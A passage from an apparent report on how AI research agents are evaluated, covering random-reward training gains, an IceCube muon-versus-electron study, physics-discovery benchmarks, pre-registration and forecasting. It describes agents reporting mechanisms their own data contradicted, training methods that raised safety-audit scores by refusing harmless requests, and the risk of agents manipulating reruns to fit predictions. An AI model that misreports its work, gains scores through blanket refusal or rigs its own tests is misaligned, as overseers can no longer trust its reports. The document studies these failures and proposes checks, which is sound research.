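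Mao and colleagues also trained a checkpoint on questions made of random tokens, which contain no mathematics to solve or remember. When they kept the instruction to solve a problem and show the working, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, it stayed between 14.5% and 23% across 32 runs. The 68.5% is also the best of 32 runs, so it doesn't show the typical gain, but the gap between the best runs in each condition is still striking.

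Mao and colleagues infer that training can bring out abilities that a model has but rarely uses. They admit that the model may instead have learned a more reliable way of writing its answers. That would still improve performance, but it would not be the better reasoning that people had inferred from the test score.

### What the tests can separate

| Test | Clipping amplifies habits | Memorised test problems | Current strength | Fit with the task | Result |
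|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Llama and OLMo models on MATH-500 | Little gain without a useful habit | Little gain | Little gain | Little gain | Little gain or a loss |
| Completing MATH-500 problems from 60% | No prediction | Qwen often succeeds | No prediction | No prediction | Qwen 54.6%, Llama 3.8% |
| RandomCalculation, ten steps | Little gain | No gain | Little gain if the task is hard | Little gain if fit is poor | No reliable gain |
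| KOR-Bench Operation | Gain possible | No gain | Depends on starting accuracy | Gain | Qwen +26.4, Llama +8.8 |
| Fresh arithmetic, OLMo-2 at 13.5% | Gain possible | No gain | Little gain | Gain if pass@k is high | +26.8 on average, but erratic |
| Removing clipping | Gain disappears | Depends on how recall is triggered | Gain remains | No prediction | Studies conflict |
| Resetting layers 18–20 | Depends on where the habit is stored | Loss only on leaked problems | No special loss on leaked problems | No special loss on leaked problems | Loss on leaked problems only |
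| Same responses and rewards, two checkpoints | Can differ | No difference on fresh problems | No difference | Can differ | Later checkpoint gained more |

LiveMathBench and RandomCalculation mainly restored a properly held-out test set. This mattered because MATH-500 could not show whether Qwen had improved on unfamiliar problems. The partial prompts revealed why new problems were needed. But a failure on RandomCalculation does little to help choose between the clipping, strength and fit explanations, because all three can account for it.

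KOR-Bench and the OLMo-2 experiments use problems that the models can't have memorised and still show gains, so contamination can't be the general explanation. Giving two checkpoints the same responses separates the learner's strength from its other properties, which a fresh test set could not do. Removing clipping is also the right kind of test for the clipping explanation, although the results conflict.

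### The dispute in late 2026

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), an October survey of 58 studies, lists clipping, contamination and model strength as competing explanations and calls the question open. The studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models, and these differences may explain why two studies disagree. The evidence is also narrow, since 44 of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

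Shao and colleagues have become more confident about the mechanism. In June 2025, they left the exact mechanism to future work. In the abstract of their February 2026 revision, they give clipping bias as the explanation and add that large gains on Qwen need not reflect real improvements in capability. Chen and colleagues had published contrary results two months earlier. In September 2026, Mao and colleagues argued that none of the three explanations is complete.

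The gains may have more than one cause. Memorisation probably contributed to Qwen's gain on MATH-500, given the partial prompts and the layer resets, but something else must explain the gains on fresh problems. The role of clipping remains unclear, partly because the runs vary so much. Suppose a run with clipping succeeds half the time and a run without it succeeds a quarter of the time. Separating the two rates by three standard errors would take about 63 runs of each. With six runs of each, the standard error of the difference would be about 27 percentage points, which is larger than the 25-point difference.

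### Designing a discriminating test

To tell rival explanations apart, researchers should list the mechanisms that could produce the same gain before they choose the test data. For Qwen on MATH-500, these include remembered answers (contamination), more frequent use of code, and better handling of the format. Wu, Zhang and colleagues designed RandomCalculation to separate contamination from mathematical strength, so it was poorly suited to separating contamination from more frequent use of code.

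The next step is to find a condition under which the rival explanations predict different results. One option is to change the numbers in the MATH-500 problems so that the remembered answers become wrong. The gain from random rewards should vanish on the altered problems if it comes only from better recall of those answers, but remain if it comes from encouraging the model to write code. Shao and colleagues report that, even before training with random rewards, Qwen stays accurate when the numbers change, which suggests that it does more than recite answers. The test would need the same comparison after that training.

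A gain that remained could still come from better formatting. The researchers could check this by scoring the untrained model with the prompt that suits it best. If that score matches the trained model's, no improvement in reasoning is left to explain. They could also forbid code during training and testing, which should remove the gain if code is responsible and leave it if formatting is.

Before running these tests, researchers should settle which prompt and answer-checking program to use, at which training step to measure accuracy, and how many runs to do, and they should commit to reporting the average instead of the best run. Otherwise they can look at the results and then pick whichever choice favours their explanation. An irrelevant prompt moved Qwen's score by 19.4 points, almost as much as the random rewards did, so a careless choice of prompt could hide the whole effect or create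 one.

The same steps apply when a research agent invents a new reward and claims that it raised the score. The first comparison should be a run with random rewards and everything else unchanged. If the gain remains, the agent's explanation is probably wrong, and the remaining tests can help find the real cause. If the gain disappears, the information in the reward matters, but the agent may still be wrong about which part.

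## The particle-detector study: checking an explanation under changed conditions

To tell apart the rival explanations of random rewards, researchers had to find conditions where the explanations predicted different results. In Eulig's *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (June 2026), several research agents had already run their experiments under such conditions. The results in their own tables contradicted their explanations, but the agents reported the explanations anyway.

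### Muons, electrons and early light

The agents worked on a problem from neutrino astronomy. Neutrinos pass through almost everything, but occasionally one hits a molecule of ice and produces a charged particle, which gives off a flash of blue light called Cherenkov light. The IceCube observatory records these flashes with more than 5,000 light sensors frozen into a cubic kilometre of ice at the South Pole (Halzen and Kelley, 2024). Some neutrinos produce a muon, a heavier relative of the electron, which leaves a long straight track of light. Others produce an electron, which sets off a compact shower of particles. Telling them apart helps because IceCube can determine the direction of a high-energy muon track to within about 0.3 degrees, but that of a shower only to within about 5 degrees.

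Eulig gave each agent a simulator of a single sensor in ice and asked whether the light's arrival times could be used to distinguish muons from electrons. The agent chose the particle and its distance from the sensor, between 10 and 25 m, and got back the arrival time of every photon (particle of light) that the sensor detected. Each run simulated 50 particles, or events, at a fixed energy, and the agent could make at most six runs. Eulig also warned the agents in the prompts that a real sensor would record only about ten pulses of light per event.

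Eulig already knew a good measure, the early-photon fraction. For a window of W nanoseconds (billionths of a second), it is

f(W) = photons arriving within W ns of the event's first photon / all photons in the event

If five photons arrive at 0, 0.4, 0.9, 3 and 80 ns, three fall within the first nanosecond, so f(1) is 0.6. Muons tend to have a higher f(1) than showers. A muon emits its light in a cone at about 42 degrees to its path, so the light that reaches the sensor directly comes from a short stretch of the track and arrives at almost the same time. A shower sends out light in many directions, and its earliest light arrives more spread out in time.

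With a one-nanosecond window, muons ranked first in every run at 10, 17 and 20 m. At 25 m, where a typical event delivers only about four photons, the order varied from run to run. These results come from a simulation. IceCube's time stamps are accurate to about 2 ns, according to Halzen and Kelley, so a one-nanosecond window might not work on the real instrument.

### Four prompts and a coding rule

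Claude Opus 4.6 attempted the task 20 times, five times with each of four prompts. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro each made one attempt per prompt.

Prompt A contained little more than the question. Prompt B added a compulsory five-step review that included writing down how each conclusion might fail at another distance. Prompt C supplied the formula for the early-photon fraction and the physics behind it. Prompt D gave the agent two claims as background. The first, that arrival times should be more spread out for muons, is broadly right at the larger distances. The second, that electrons should produce more early light, is wrong. The agent had to test both claims, pick the best measure and explain why it worked.

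Eulig then applied a coding rule to each final report. The first step was to recompute, from the agent's data, the separation the agent had demonstrated. If the separation didn't reappear, the episode was an ordinary failure that a check of the outcome would catch. If it did, the result counted as correct and Eulig examined the explanation. An episode was coded as "correct answer, wrong mechanism" if the agent's data contradicted the explanation within the range the agent claimed for it, or if the agent stated the explanation as a general rule and its data contradicted that rule at some distance. An agent that offered no explanation could not fall into this category.

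| Prompt | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: question only | 3 of 5 | No | No (result failed) |
| B: five-step review | 0 of 5 | Yes | Yes |
| C: formula supplied | 0 of 5 | No | No |
| D: partly false background | 1 of 5 | Yes | No |

That makes 4 of 20 episodes with the main model and 3 of 8 with the other two. The study's abstract on the conference website, *Position*, gives 4 of 8 for those two. The extra case is probably Gemini 2.5 Pro's attempt with prompt A. The model reported near-complete separation at 10 m, but recomputing the score from the same run gave 0.56, where 0.5 is chance, so the full paper treats the attempt as a failed result.

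The zero for prompt B is weak evidence that the review worked, because four of the five agents gave up on timing and proposed no mechanism that could be wrong. Three of those four counted photons instead, which does separate the particles when they pass close by. Both Gemini models did propose a mechanism under the same prompt, and both were wrong. Of the main model's 20 reports, 14 contained an explanation. Prompt C had supplied five of these. Of the nine that the agents had to work out themselves, four failed the rule.

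These are small numbers, and Eulig claims only that the failure occurs, not how often. Eulig was also the only annotator and coded the episodes after the runs. Anyone can recompute the measures from the published simulation data, but deciding whether a sentence in a report claims something about all distances takes judgement. A second reader might have judged some sentences differently.

### A timing measure that depended on brightness

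The agents made the same mistake in all three cases under prompt A. Each agent presented some other statistic first, such as the number of photons, but based its explanation on its own version of the early-photon fraction. This version used the first 20–25% of the interval between the event's first and last photon as its window, instead of a fixed time.

| Measure | Distance | Muons | Electrons |
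|---|---|---|---|
| Relative window | 10 m | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| Relative window | 25 m | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| One-nanosecond window | 10 m | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| One-nanosecond window | 17 m | 0.28 | 0.14 |

At 10 m the relative window separates the particles well, and electrons score higher. The agents concluded that an electron's compact shower produces a sharper front of light. None of the three agents computed the one-nanosecond window, which shows the reverse on the same events. The share of light that arrives right at the start is more than twice as large for muons as for electrons.

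The relative window is a problem because its length depends on when the last photon arrives. In the five-photon example above, the last photon arrives at 80 ns, so the first quarter lasts 20 ns and contains four of the five photons, which gives a score of 0.8. If that photon had arrived at 8 ns, the first quarter would last 2 ns and contain three photons, which gives a score of 0.6. The other four photons arrive at the same times in both cases, and f(1) stays at 0.6.

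A bright event is more likely to include a very late photon. At 10 m, the median electron event had 114 photons and the median muon event had 14, so the electron events usually had a longer range of arrival times, and most of their light arrived in the first quarter of that range.

An invented example shows how much brightness alone can change the relative window. Suppose muon light and electron light have the same timing, with 95% of photons spread evenly over the first 40 ns and 5% arriving at 400 ns. An event with 114 photons has a 99.7% chance of including a late photon, while an event with 14 has a 51% chance. If an event includes a late photon, its first quarter lasts about 100 ns and contains all the early photons. Otherwise, its first quarter lasts about 10 ns and contains little more than a quarter of the photons. The relative window would therefore average about 0.95 for the bright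 events and 0.60 for the dim ones. With four photons in each event, both averages would be 0.44.

The agents' figures follow this pattern quite closely. By 25 m, both particles deliver about four photons per event, and the separation is gone. When Eulig pooled about 500 events per particle from the episodes with prompts C and D, the order at 25 m reversed slightly, with 0.53 for muons and 0.48 for electrons.

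Fresh events at 10 m would have confirmed the agents' measure, because electrons are brighter at that distance in every sample. But the agents' explanation, that electrons have the sharper front, would still mislead anyone who used it. An engineer relying on it might build a filter that labels events with a lot of light in the first nanosecond as electrons, and the filter would sort them the wrong way round.

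### Episode 19

The remaining case with the main model came from prompt D. All five agents that received the false statement about early light tested and rejected it. One of them, the agent in episode 19, tabulated early-photon fractions of 0.365, 0.365 and 0.363 for muons at 10, 20 and 25 m, and 0.170, 0.200 and 0.338 for electrons, so the fraction was higher for muons at every distance.

The agent then dismissed this measure because, it said, the direction was not reliable, although the same table shows that it was. It instead chose the spread of the arrival times within an event, measured as their standard deviation. It explained that light from different points along a muon's track takes different times to reach the sensor, which should spread the arrivals over 10–15 ns. At 10 m, where this effect should separate the particles best, the agent had measured a spread of 6.73 ns for muons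 and 6.52 ns for electrons. The spread separated the particles clearly only at 20 and 25 m.

Eulig's later analysis points to a different cause. Removing the latest 5% of photons from every event cut the muons' average spread from 7.2 to 2.6 ns at 10 m and from 11.4 to 5.0 ns at 25 m. If the track's length produced the spread, the bulk of the photons should show it, and this trimming should remove little of it. The spread came instead from a few late photons, which had scattered in the ice or came from electrons that the muon had knocked loose. The same trimming hardly changed the early-photon fraction.

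Eulig concludes that being honest about evidence and explaining it correctly are separate qualities, because one agent did the first without the second. This seems right, though the example is a little less striking than it sounds. Prompt D also included the statement that muon arrivals spread out because the light starts from a range of distances. The agent's explanation in Episode 19 elaborates on that statement, so the agent discarded one half of the background it was given and kept the reasoning in the other half.

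The prompt's wording may explain why the agent corrected only one half. It asked which particle had more early light and which had the wider spread. The data showed the opposite of the prompt's claim about early light but agreed with its claim about the spread at all three distances, though only just at 10 m. The instructions did not require the agent to check whether the spread was as large as the geometry implied, or whether it was largest where the geometry implied it should be. An agent can therefore give up a false statement and still defend a false cause if it tests only the statement. Gemini 2.5 Flash did much the same under this prompt, while Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the false statement and chose the one-nanosecond fraction with a correct explanation.

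### Checking an explanation at another distance

Eulig proposes a regime-shift check, where a regime is a range of conditions such as a range of distances. The evaluator first extracts the mechanism from the agent's report. In Gemini 2.5 Flash's attempt with prompt B, for example, the agent argued that an electron's shower spreads out its light, so electron events have the wider range of arrival times at every distance.

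The evaluator then uses the mechanism to predict which particle will have the larger spread at a neighbouring setting that the agent did not use to support the claim. The agent's evidence came from 10 m, where the spread was 5.68 ns for electrons and 4.73 ns for muons. The evaluator predicts that the spread will again be larger for electrons at 20 m.

Next, the evaluator looks up the result at that setting, or runs the simulator once if nobody has tried it. The agent had tried it and got 9.10 ns for electrons and 10.25 ns for muons. The prediction fails, so the evaluator sends the explanation to a human before anyone accepts a claim that depends on it. The agent's data at 25 m also contradict the explanation.

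Eulig's check differs from an ordinary out-of-distribution test because the explanation determines what result to expect. It also compares the claim with simulated data, so a persuasive argument doesn't help a wrong mechanism pass. A second language model that only read the report might have accepted the wrong mechanism.

The check flagged four of the seven cases, but two of the four reveal weaknesses in the check itself. In episode 19, the simplest directional prediction is that muons will have the wider spread at 10 m, and they did, by 0.21 ns. The explanation fails only if the evaluator uses the figure of 10–15 ns or predicts that the gap between the particles will be largest at 10 m. Both are fair readings of the agent's claim, but a hurried evaluator could have tested only the simplest prediction and passed the explanation.

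The other weakness is that a run of 50 events is noisy. With prompt D, Gemini 2.5 Flash claimed that muons have the wider spread, but its run at 25 m gave 8.04 ns for muons and 8.89 ns for electrons. Eulig notes that muons have the wider spread at 25 m when all the runs are pooled, so the prediction had the right direction and failed by chance. Rejecting the explanation was still correct, because the trimming shows that the spread comes from stragglers, but that run was poor evidence against it.

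A single run is too small to show reliably which spread is larger. The order of the two spreads was reversed in 5 of 26 runs at 25 m and in 10 of 25 at 10 m. If the gap between them is normally distributed across runs, the average gap would reach three standard errors after about a dozen runs at 25 m and about 140 at 10 m. Eulig estimates that the check needs at most one extra run, which is enough for a measure as steady as the early-photon fraction at 10 or 20 m, but not for the spread. With six runs of 50 events each, the agents could not have settled the order at 10 m, but they could have reported it as uncertain.

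### When the claim is modest

The regime-shift check did not flag the three agents that used the relative window. They had noticed that the separation faded with distance and had limited their explanations to 10 m, so the tie at 25 m did not contradict those explanations.

For these cases Eulig used a companion check, which takes a measure already known to be sound and recomputes it on the same data. The agents said that electrons have the sharper front, but the one-nanosecond window gives 0.37 for muons and 0.17 for electrons at 10 m, so the claim is false. The check takes one calculation and no new simulation. But the evaluator has to know the correct measure in advance, so it suits replications and benchmarks built on settled physics, not open problems.

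A targeted ablation might have worked there. Someone who suspected that brightness affected the result could keep a random 14 photons from each electron event at 10 m, which makes the two particles about equally bright, and recompute the relative window. The electrons' lead should remain if their light has a sharper front and disappear if the lead came from the number of photons. Running this test requires suspecting brightness, but not having a correct measure. All three agents had the photon counts in their files.

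The two checks together flag all seven cases. However, Eulig built them after coding the episodes and says the result shows consistency with the existing cases, not a detection rate. A fair trial would apply the checks to new episodes, with the evaluator writing down each prediction before seeing the data for that distance.

Passing is also weaker evidence than failing. Suppose an agent had looked only at 20 m, found that muons have the wider spread, and attributed this to the length of the track. That explanation would predict a wider spread for muons at 25 m too, and enough runs would confirm the prediction. The explanation would pass even though it is wrong, because the stragglers give muons the wider spread at both distances. The check as Eulig describes it does not require the evaluator to name any rival explanations, so the evaluator may pick a new setting where the rivals all predict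 the same result as the agent's explanation.

### Other simulated worlds

Eulig's evidence comes from one simulator at one energy. Other researchers have found the same gap between prediction and explanation in simulations of invented physics, where they know the true law because they wrote it.

In *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?*, Chauhan (2026) slightly altered familiar laws and asked an agent to recover them from data. In eight of the 20 trials with altered laws, the agent's proposed law predicted unseen motion well, but in six of those eight it was wrong. In one trial, the true drag on a moving object grew as its speed to the power of 1.6. The agent's analysis favoured a power of about 1.54, but it reported ordinary drag, proportional to speed, because that was simpler. The reported law's errors on the held-out tests were 0.023 and 0.084, both within the limit of 0.10.

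A regime-shift check could show that the proportional-drag law is wrong by changing the speed. If the two laws agree at some speed, then at four times that speed proportional drag is 4 times as strong and the true drag about 9.2 times. The laws' predictions evidently differed less than that in the held-out tests. Chauhan also found the reverse error under an altered law of gravity, where the agent recovered the right law in four of five trials but predicted the motion well enough in only one, perhaps because small errors build up over many orbits. A correct mechanism can therefore fail a prediction test that also depends on precise constants. Chauhan had graded only 22 of 60 planned trials, so these counts are provisional.

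An agent can also keep a wrong law because it never tests the conditions where that law would fail. Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoverPhysics*, built 22 simulated worlds with unusual forces and graded the agents' predictions and explanations separately. Of the eleven models they tested, the one with the most accurate predictions did not have the best explanations. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned*, replayed 31 earlier runs from these worlds. One agent named the wrong force law, yet its predictions matched every held-out path to within the noise. It had experimented only under mild conditions, where the wrong law and the right one give similar results.

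He and colleagues showed an agent two figures after each experiment, one for how badly its current law fitted its own data and one for the range of conditions it had covered. In a world with three hidden kinds of particle, the agent's explanation scored 0.4 out of 1 without these figures and 1.0 with them. Each score comes from a single run, and the agent changed course because of the poor fit, not because it noticed untested conditions. The result supports having agents compare their laws with data they already hold, which was needed in episode 19, more than it supports sending them to new settings.

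Supervised agents sometimes do this sort of checking well. In a collider study by Gao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), *Towards AI-Agent-Accelerated Research in High-Energy Physics*, an agent's first explanation for a distortion was nearby jets of particles. The agent tested this explanation, rejected the nearby-jet measure as unsuitable, and built further controls to trace the cause.

Models newer than those Eulig tested still have trouble with mechanisms. Geng and colleagues also checked whether each mechanism in their benchmark respected basic assumptions of its field. GPT 6 Astra's mechanisms failed this check on 10 of 26 problems and Claude Fable 5.1's on 15, while the human scientists' passed on all 26. Violating a field's assumptions is a different fault from defending a measure with the wrong physics, so these results don't show how current models would do on the muon task. Eulig has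 published the prompts, the simulation output and the checking script, and each episode needs only six short simulations, so repeating the study with current models and a second annotator should take little effort.

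## Frozen method papers and agent forecasts: what to commit to before a run

The agents in Eulig's particle-detector study explained their results after seeing them, and nobody had asked them to predict the data beforehand. In pre-registration, investigators record what they will measure, how they will analyse it and what they expect to find before an experiment runs, in a form they cannot change later. If the expected result follows from a mechanism claim, the experiment can show that the claim is wrong.

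Pre-registration mainly prevents researchers from inventing a hypothesis after seeing the result and presenting it as if it had come first. The psychologist Norbert Kerr named this HARKing, for "hypothesizing after the results are known". Suppose a method does nothing, and an agent compares it with the baseline on 20 separate kinds of example. If each comparison has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64%. The agent can then write that its method works by treating rare examples better, and report only the comparison that agrees. A reader will think the risk of a false alarm was 5%, which would have been true if the agent had named rare examples at the start.

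Medical researchers registered clinical trials long before psychologists did the same for their studies. A large replication project published in 2015 persuaded psychologists to adopt the practice, according to *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026). In that project, 97% of the original studies had statistically significant results, but only 36% of the repeat studies did. Preregistered studies have since tended to report smaller effects and more null results.

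### Prediction and accommodation

Philosophers disagree about whether predicting a result supports a theory more than fitting the theory to a known result, which they call accommodation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces the dispute to the nineteenth century, when William Whewell held that a theory could not predict a surprising fact by chance, while John Stuart Mill thought that such successes impressed only "the ignorant vulgar". In the twentieth century, Imre Lakatos argued that a research programme, a core of ideas with adjustable assumptions around it, advances only if its new versions predict new facts.

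Patrick Maher's coin example is probably the best argument for prediction. One person watches 99 tosses, recites the results, and adds that the next toss will be heads. Another writes down predictions for all 100 tosses before the first one, including heads for the last, and gets the first 99 right. Both have the same theory and evidence, but most people would trust only the second person about the last toss. Guessing 99 tosses by luck is very unlikely, so the second person almost certainly has a reliable method.

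Critics argue that how strongly data support a theory cannot depend on timing or on what the theorist had in mind. Deborah Mayo gives the example of calculating a class's average exam score from the list of scores. The hypothesis that the average is x comes straight from the data, yet the data could hardly support it better. John Maynard Keynes argued that prediction seems special because people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other reason to believe it, and that reason gives the hypothesis its extra credibility.

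John Worrall takes a position between these two. In *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, he argues that evidential support depends on whether the theory needed the data to fill a gap, not on the order of theory and evidence in itself. The wave theory of light, for instance, does not specify the wavelength of sodium light. Physicists can calculate it from a pattern of light and dark bands, but the pattern then supports that wavelength only if the wave theory is already credible. If the same wavelength gives the right pattern in a different experiment, that supports the wave theory too.

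*Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (Hitchcock and Sober, 2004) suggests that accommodation, which means building a theory to fit data already in hand, is a bad method only when it fails to guard against overfitting. Someone who has all the data can fit a theory to its noise. A correct prediction of later data is evidence that this did not happen. But if readers can compare two theories directly for fit and simplicity, it makes no difference which one came with a prediction.

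Readers of an agent's report are rarely in that position. They see only the explanation the agent kept, and an agent can write a fluent explanation of any result in seconds. A dated prediction shows them that the agent did not choose its explanation to suit the result. Worrall's argument also shows why a date isn't always necessary. Eulig's regime-shift check could use data the agents had already collected, because they had not used those data to support their explanations.

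Prediction also has a drawback, which is that it gives the predictor a motive to make the prediction come true. Dellsén (2021) argues in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction* that data are less likely to be manipulated or fabricated if the theory came afterwards. An agent that can rerun its own experiment also has the means to do this, which is a good reason to let somebody else run the test.

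### 1,601 frozen papers

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports the largest experiment so far with committing agents to a text in advance. It followed Anthropic's April 2026 study of weak-to-strong supervision. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train small language models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users against the evidence) and compliance with disguised harmful requests.

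Five agents worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours, and each method had about 30 minutes of training on one GPU. For each benchmark, the researchers measured the fraction of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score that the method closed. They then took the geometric mean of these fractions across three to five benchmarks, so a method had to improve on every benchmark to score above zero.

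Before training, the agent had to write a short paper, without results, that covered the motivation, related work, training objective, data and settings. The system froze this text before anyone saw a score and later posted it with the result. An AI monitor compared the paper with the code and rejected the method if they differed materially or if the paper left out an essential detail. Such a monitor might have caught the error in The AI Scientist's denoising paper, which described an upscaled input that the code never passed on.

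The agents produced 1,601 methods. For all ten behaviours, the method at the top of the leaderboard beat the untrained model on a held-out benchmark the agents had never seen. For each behaviour, Chen and colleagues then applied the leading method with the best held-out score to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the gains persisted. When tested with Petri, an auditing tool in which one model invents situations to provoke bad behaviour in another, the same methods did better than no training in almost every comparison. The researchers had not used Petri to select these methods, so these results are strong evidence that the methods work.

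### What the papers predicted

The instructions for the papers call for a neutral abstract that claims no outcome. The motivation must argue from first principles why the bad behaviour arises and why the method should reduce it. The instructions do not call for the expected effect size, a condition under which the method should fail, or a rival explanation.

Chen and colleagues give an example about sycophancy. The model answers a question, a simulated user objects, and the model produces two replies, one that keeps to its answer and one that gives in. Training makes the first reply more likely relative to the second. Chen and colleagues expect this effect to carry over to new questions and to leave the model's answers unchanged when there is no pressure. Either expectation could be wrong, but they give no figures and specify no test.

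Even if the forecasts came true, they would do little to confirm the stated motivation. The paper says that imitating good replies isn't enough because imitation never makes the bad reply less likely, so the sycophancy returns on new prompts. If so, most of the improvement on new prompts should disappear when the model only imitates the good replies from the same pairs. This prediction could fail, but the paper doesn't make it. The method could therefore pass every benchmark even if plain imitation would have worked equally well.

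The held-out gains confirm that the frozen recipes work. Freezing the papers also rules out one kind of HARKing (hypothesizing after the results are known), since an agent could not rewrite its motivation after seeing the score. But the frozen explanation may still be wrong, and the gains can't distinguish it from a rival explanation that leads to the same recipe.

One check in the study did separate two explanations. In longer runs on larger models, Chen and colleagues asked agents to reduce ten kinds of harm together, as measured by Petri. A model might score better because it has learned to recognise harm or because it refuses more requests. Both explanations predict a safer audit, but only indiscriminate refusal predicts that the model will also turn down more harmless requests. The researchers had set a limit on such refusals beforehand. On a model with 32 billion parameters, the highest-scoring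 submission reached 48.02 but broke that limit, as did 68 of the 72 other rejected submissions. The best submission that passed every check scored 21.61.

### Objective or data

In a separate experiment on sycophancy, Chen and colleagues tested whether the gains came from the training objective or from the data. They reran the agents' search on one small model under three restrictions and compared the results with the unrestricted search. Two restrictions allowed only imitation of example replies, and the third also allowed self-distillation, which here means pulling the model's output probabilities towards those of a frozen copy of itself.

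| What agents could use | Best share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Any objective and any permitted data | 26.4% |
| Imitation and self-distillation, any permitted data | 18.7% |
| Imitation only, unaltered public data | 6.0% |
| Imitation only, any permitted data | 4.5% |

They conclude that the objective matters more than the data. The jump from 4.5% to 18.7% makes this plausible, but each row comes from a single search. In another ablation on the same model and behaviour, results varied more between repeated searches than between conditions, even though some conditions differed by about six and nine points. The difference between 18.7% and 26.4% could therefore be due to chance. They also did not rerun the held-out benchmark or Petri, so the comparison covers only the benchmarks that the agents were optimising.

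This experiment is better evidence about the example paper's motivation than the held-out gains are. Imitation alone did badly, as the paper suggests it would. But the search with self-distillation did much better, even though the researchers had forbidden training on preferred and rejected replies, so such training isn't the only remedy that works. The result is still exploratory because Chen and colleagues report no prediction made before the four searches.

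Chen and colleagues handle another exploratory result well. In Petri audits for deception, where lower scores are safer, the winning method scored 5.7 and a middling one 5.4. They offer three possible reasons for the lack of further improvement and say they have not run the experiments to distinguish them. Each could become a registered prediction. If the benchmarks are the limit, adding different ones should improve the best methods' audit scores. If model size or short training is the limit, larger models or longer training should help. If audits improve steadily with the logarithm of the benchmark score, each doubling of the benchmark score should lower the audit score by about the same amount.

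### Forecasts for 415 experiments

Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, asked agents for the kind of commitment that the frozen papers lacked. Six models, working either alone or as a team of copies, read seven recent papers on language processing and proposed small follow-up experiments. Each proposal stated a hypothesis and a registered event, which occurs if a particular measurement passes a threshold. The agent then gave the probability that the event would occur. Separate agents carried out the experiments, and other models judged the results. Of the 415 experiments, 412 delivered a result.

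Kanke graded the forecasts with the Brier score. If p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 when the event occurs and 0 when it doesn't, the score is

average of (p − o)²

A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event occurs and 0.49 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. The agents averaged 0.192. Forecasting every event at the rate seen on the other six papers would have scored 0.240, so the agents' forecasts had some predictive value.

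However, the agents' forecasts were not measurably better than those of a fresh copy of the same model that saw only the original paper and the registrations. The agents' score was better by 0.006, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.021 better to 0.009 worse. The agents had also read the code and searched the literature. If that had given them a better grasp of the mechanism, we might expect their forecasts to be better. Kanke points out that the design may partly explain the similar scores, because each registration had to contain enough detail for another agent to run the experiment.

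Whether an event occurred also depended heavily on where the agent had set the threshold. Four proposals tested whether a language model's own prediction errors harm its output more than random errors of the same size. All three reviewing models classified all four results as supporting the hypothesis. But the registered event occurred in only the three experiments whose proposals required a difference of more than 5 percentage points. The fourth proposal required more than 8, and the measured difference did not exceed that.

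Some agents required only the measured value to pass the threshold, while others required the end of a confidence interval to pass it, which is stricter. Among the experiments that the judges considered sound, the forecast event occurred in 45% of those with a plain threshold and 22% of those with a confidence bound. An agent's success rate therefore partly reflects how strict its tests were. Half of the sound experiments in which the event did not occur were still informative, mostly as evidence against the hypothesis, and a fifth of those in which it did occur were inconclusive.

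The registration form let agents predict that a value would fall within a range, but none did. They predicted "greater than" 384 times and "less than" 31 times. The form also had no field for rival explanations, so an agent could register a precise event without considering whether one of them also implied it.

### Predictions that rivals deny

The most successful method against deception in the study by Chen and colleagues shows how a registered prediction could test a mechanism. The method closed 82% of the gap on the benchmarks that the agents optimised. Part of the training used pairs of otherwise identical prompts, one containing a true statement and the other a false one. The model learned to continue from the true statement and correct the false one. According to the agent, these pairs make the model respond to truth instead of contradicting whatever a prompt contains.

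The rest of the training may instead explain the result. It taught the model to give the same answer with or without pressure. The best human proposal for the same problem also relied on this idea.

Predicting that the score will rise on a held-out deception benchmark cannot separate these explanations, because both imply that it will. The most-frequent-answer rule in Anthropic's April experiment would also have met such a prediction. A better test would replace the true statements in training with the same number of ordinary examples and measure how often the model wrongly "corrects" true statements. This error should become more common if the agent is right, but not change if the rival explanation is right.

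The following figures are invented, and Chen and colleagues report no such experiment. Suppose the agent's explanation implies a rise of 20 percentage points in these errors, and the experiment measures the rise with a standard error of 5 points. Suppose a second rival explanation, that the model gets less practice at continuing a text, implies a rise of 10 points. The table gives the probability that each registered prediction comes true.

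| Registered prediction | Agent's explanation (+20) | No effect (0) | Less practice (+10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors rise | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| Errors rise by more than 10 points | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| Errors rise by 15 to 25 points | 0.68 | 0.001 | 0.16 |

If the agent predicts only the direction of the change, a success doubles the odds of its explanation against "no effect" and barely changes them against "less practice". If it predicts a change of at least 10 points, a success multiplies the odds by about 43 against "no effect" and about 2 against "less practice". If it predicts a change of 15 to 25 points, those factors are about 500 and 4.

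Even if the explanation is true, the result will miss a narrow range about a third of the time. A miss therefore lowers the explanation's odds relative to "no effect" only about threefold, whereas failing to reach 10 points would lower them 43-fold. The investigators should also report the measured rise, since a rise of 14 points and one of zero both miss the range but mean very different things.

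The agent needs a basis for its figure of 20 points, such as a pilot run on another model. Without that basis, it may be able to predict only a direction. Such a prediction can still be a good test if a rival explanation predicts the opposite direction.

### Easy predictions, vague thresholds and unreported failures

Agents may favour predictions that are likely to come true. In rTaste, the event occurred for 47% of the experiments that agents ranked first and 29% of those they ranked last. A likely event can still test an explanation if it would be unlikely under the rival. To check, investigators could give the registration to two fresh copies of a model, one told to assume the agent's explanation and the other the rival, and ask each how probable the event is. If the two probabilities are close, the agent should register something else. Kanke's results give some reason to trust such forecasts,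 since the fresh copies did about as well as the agents.

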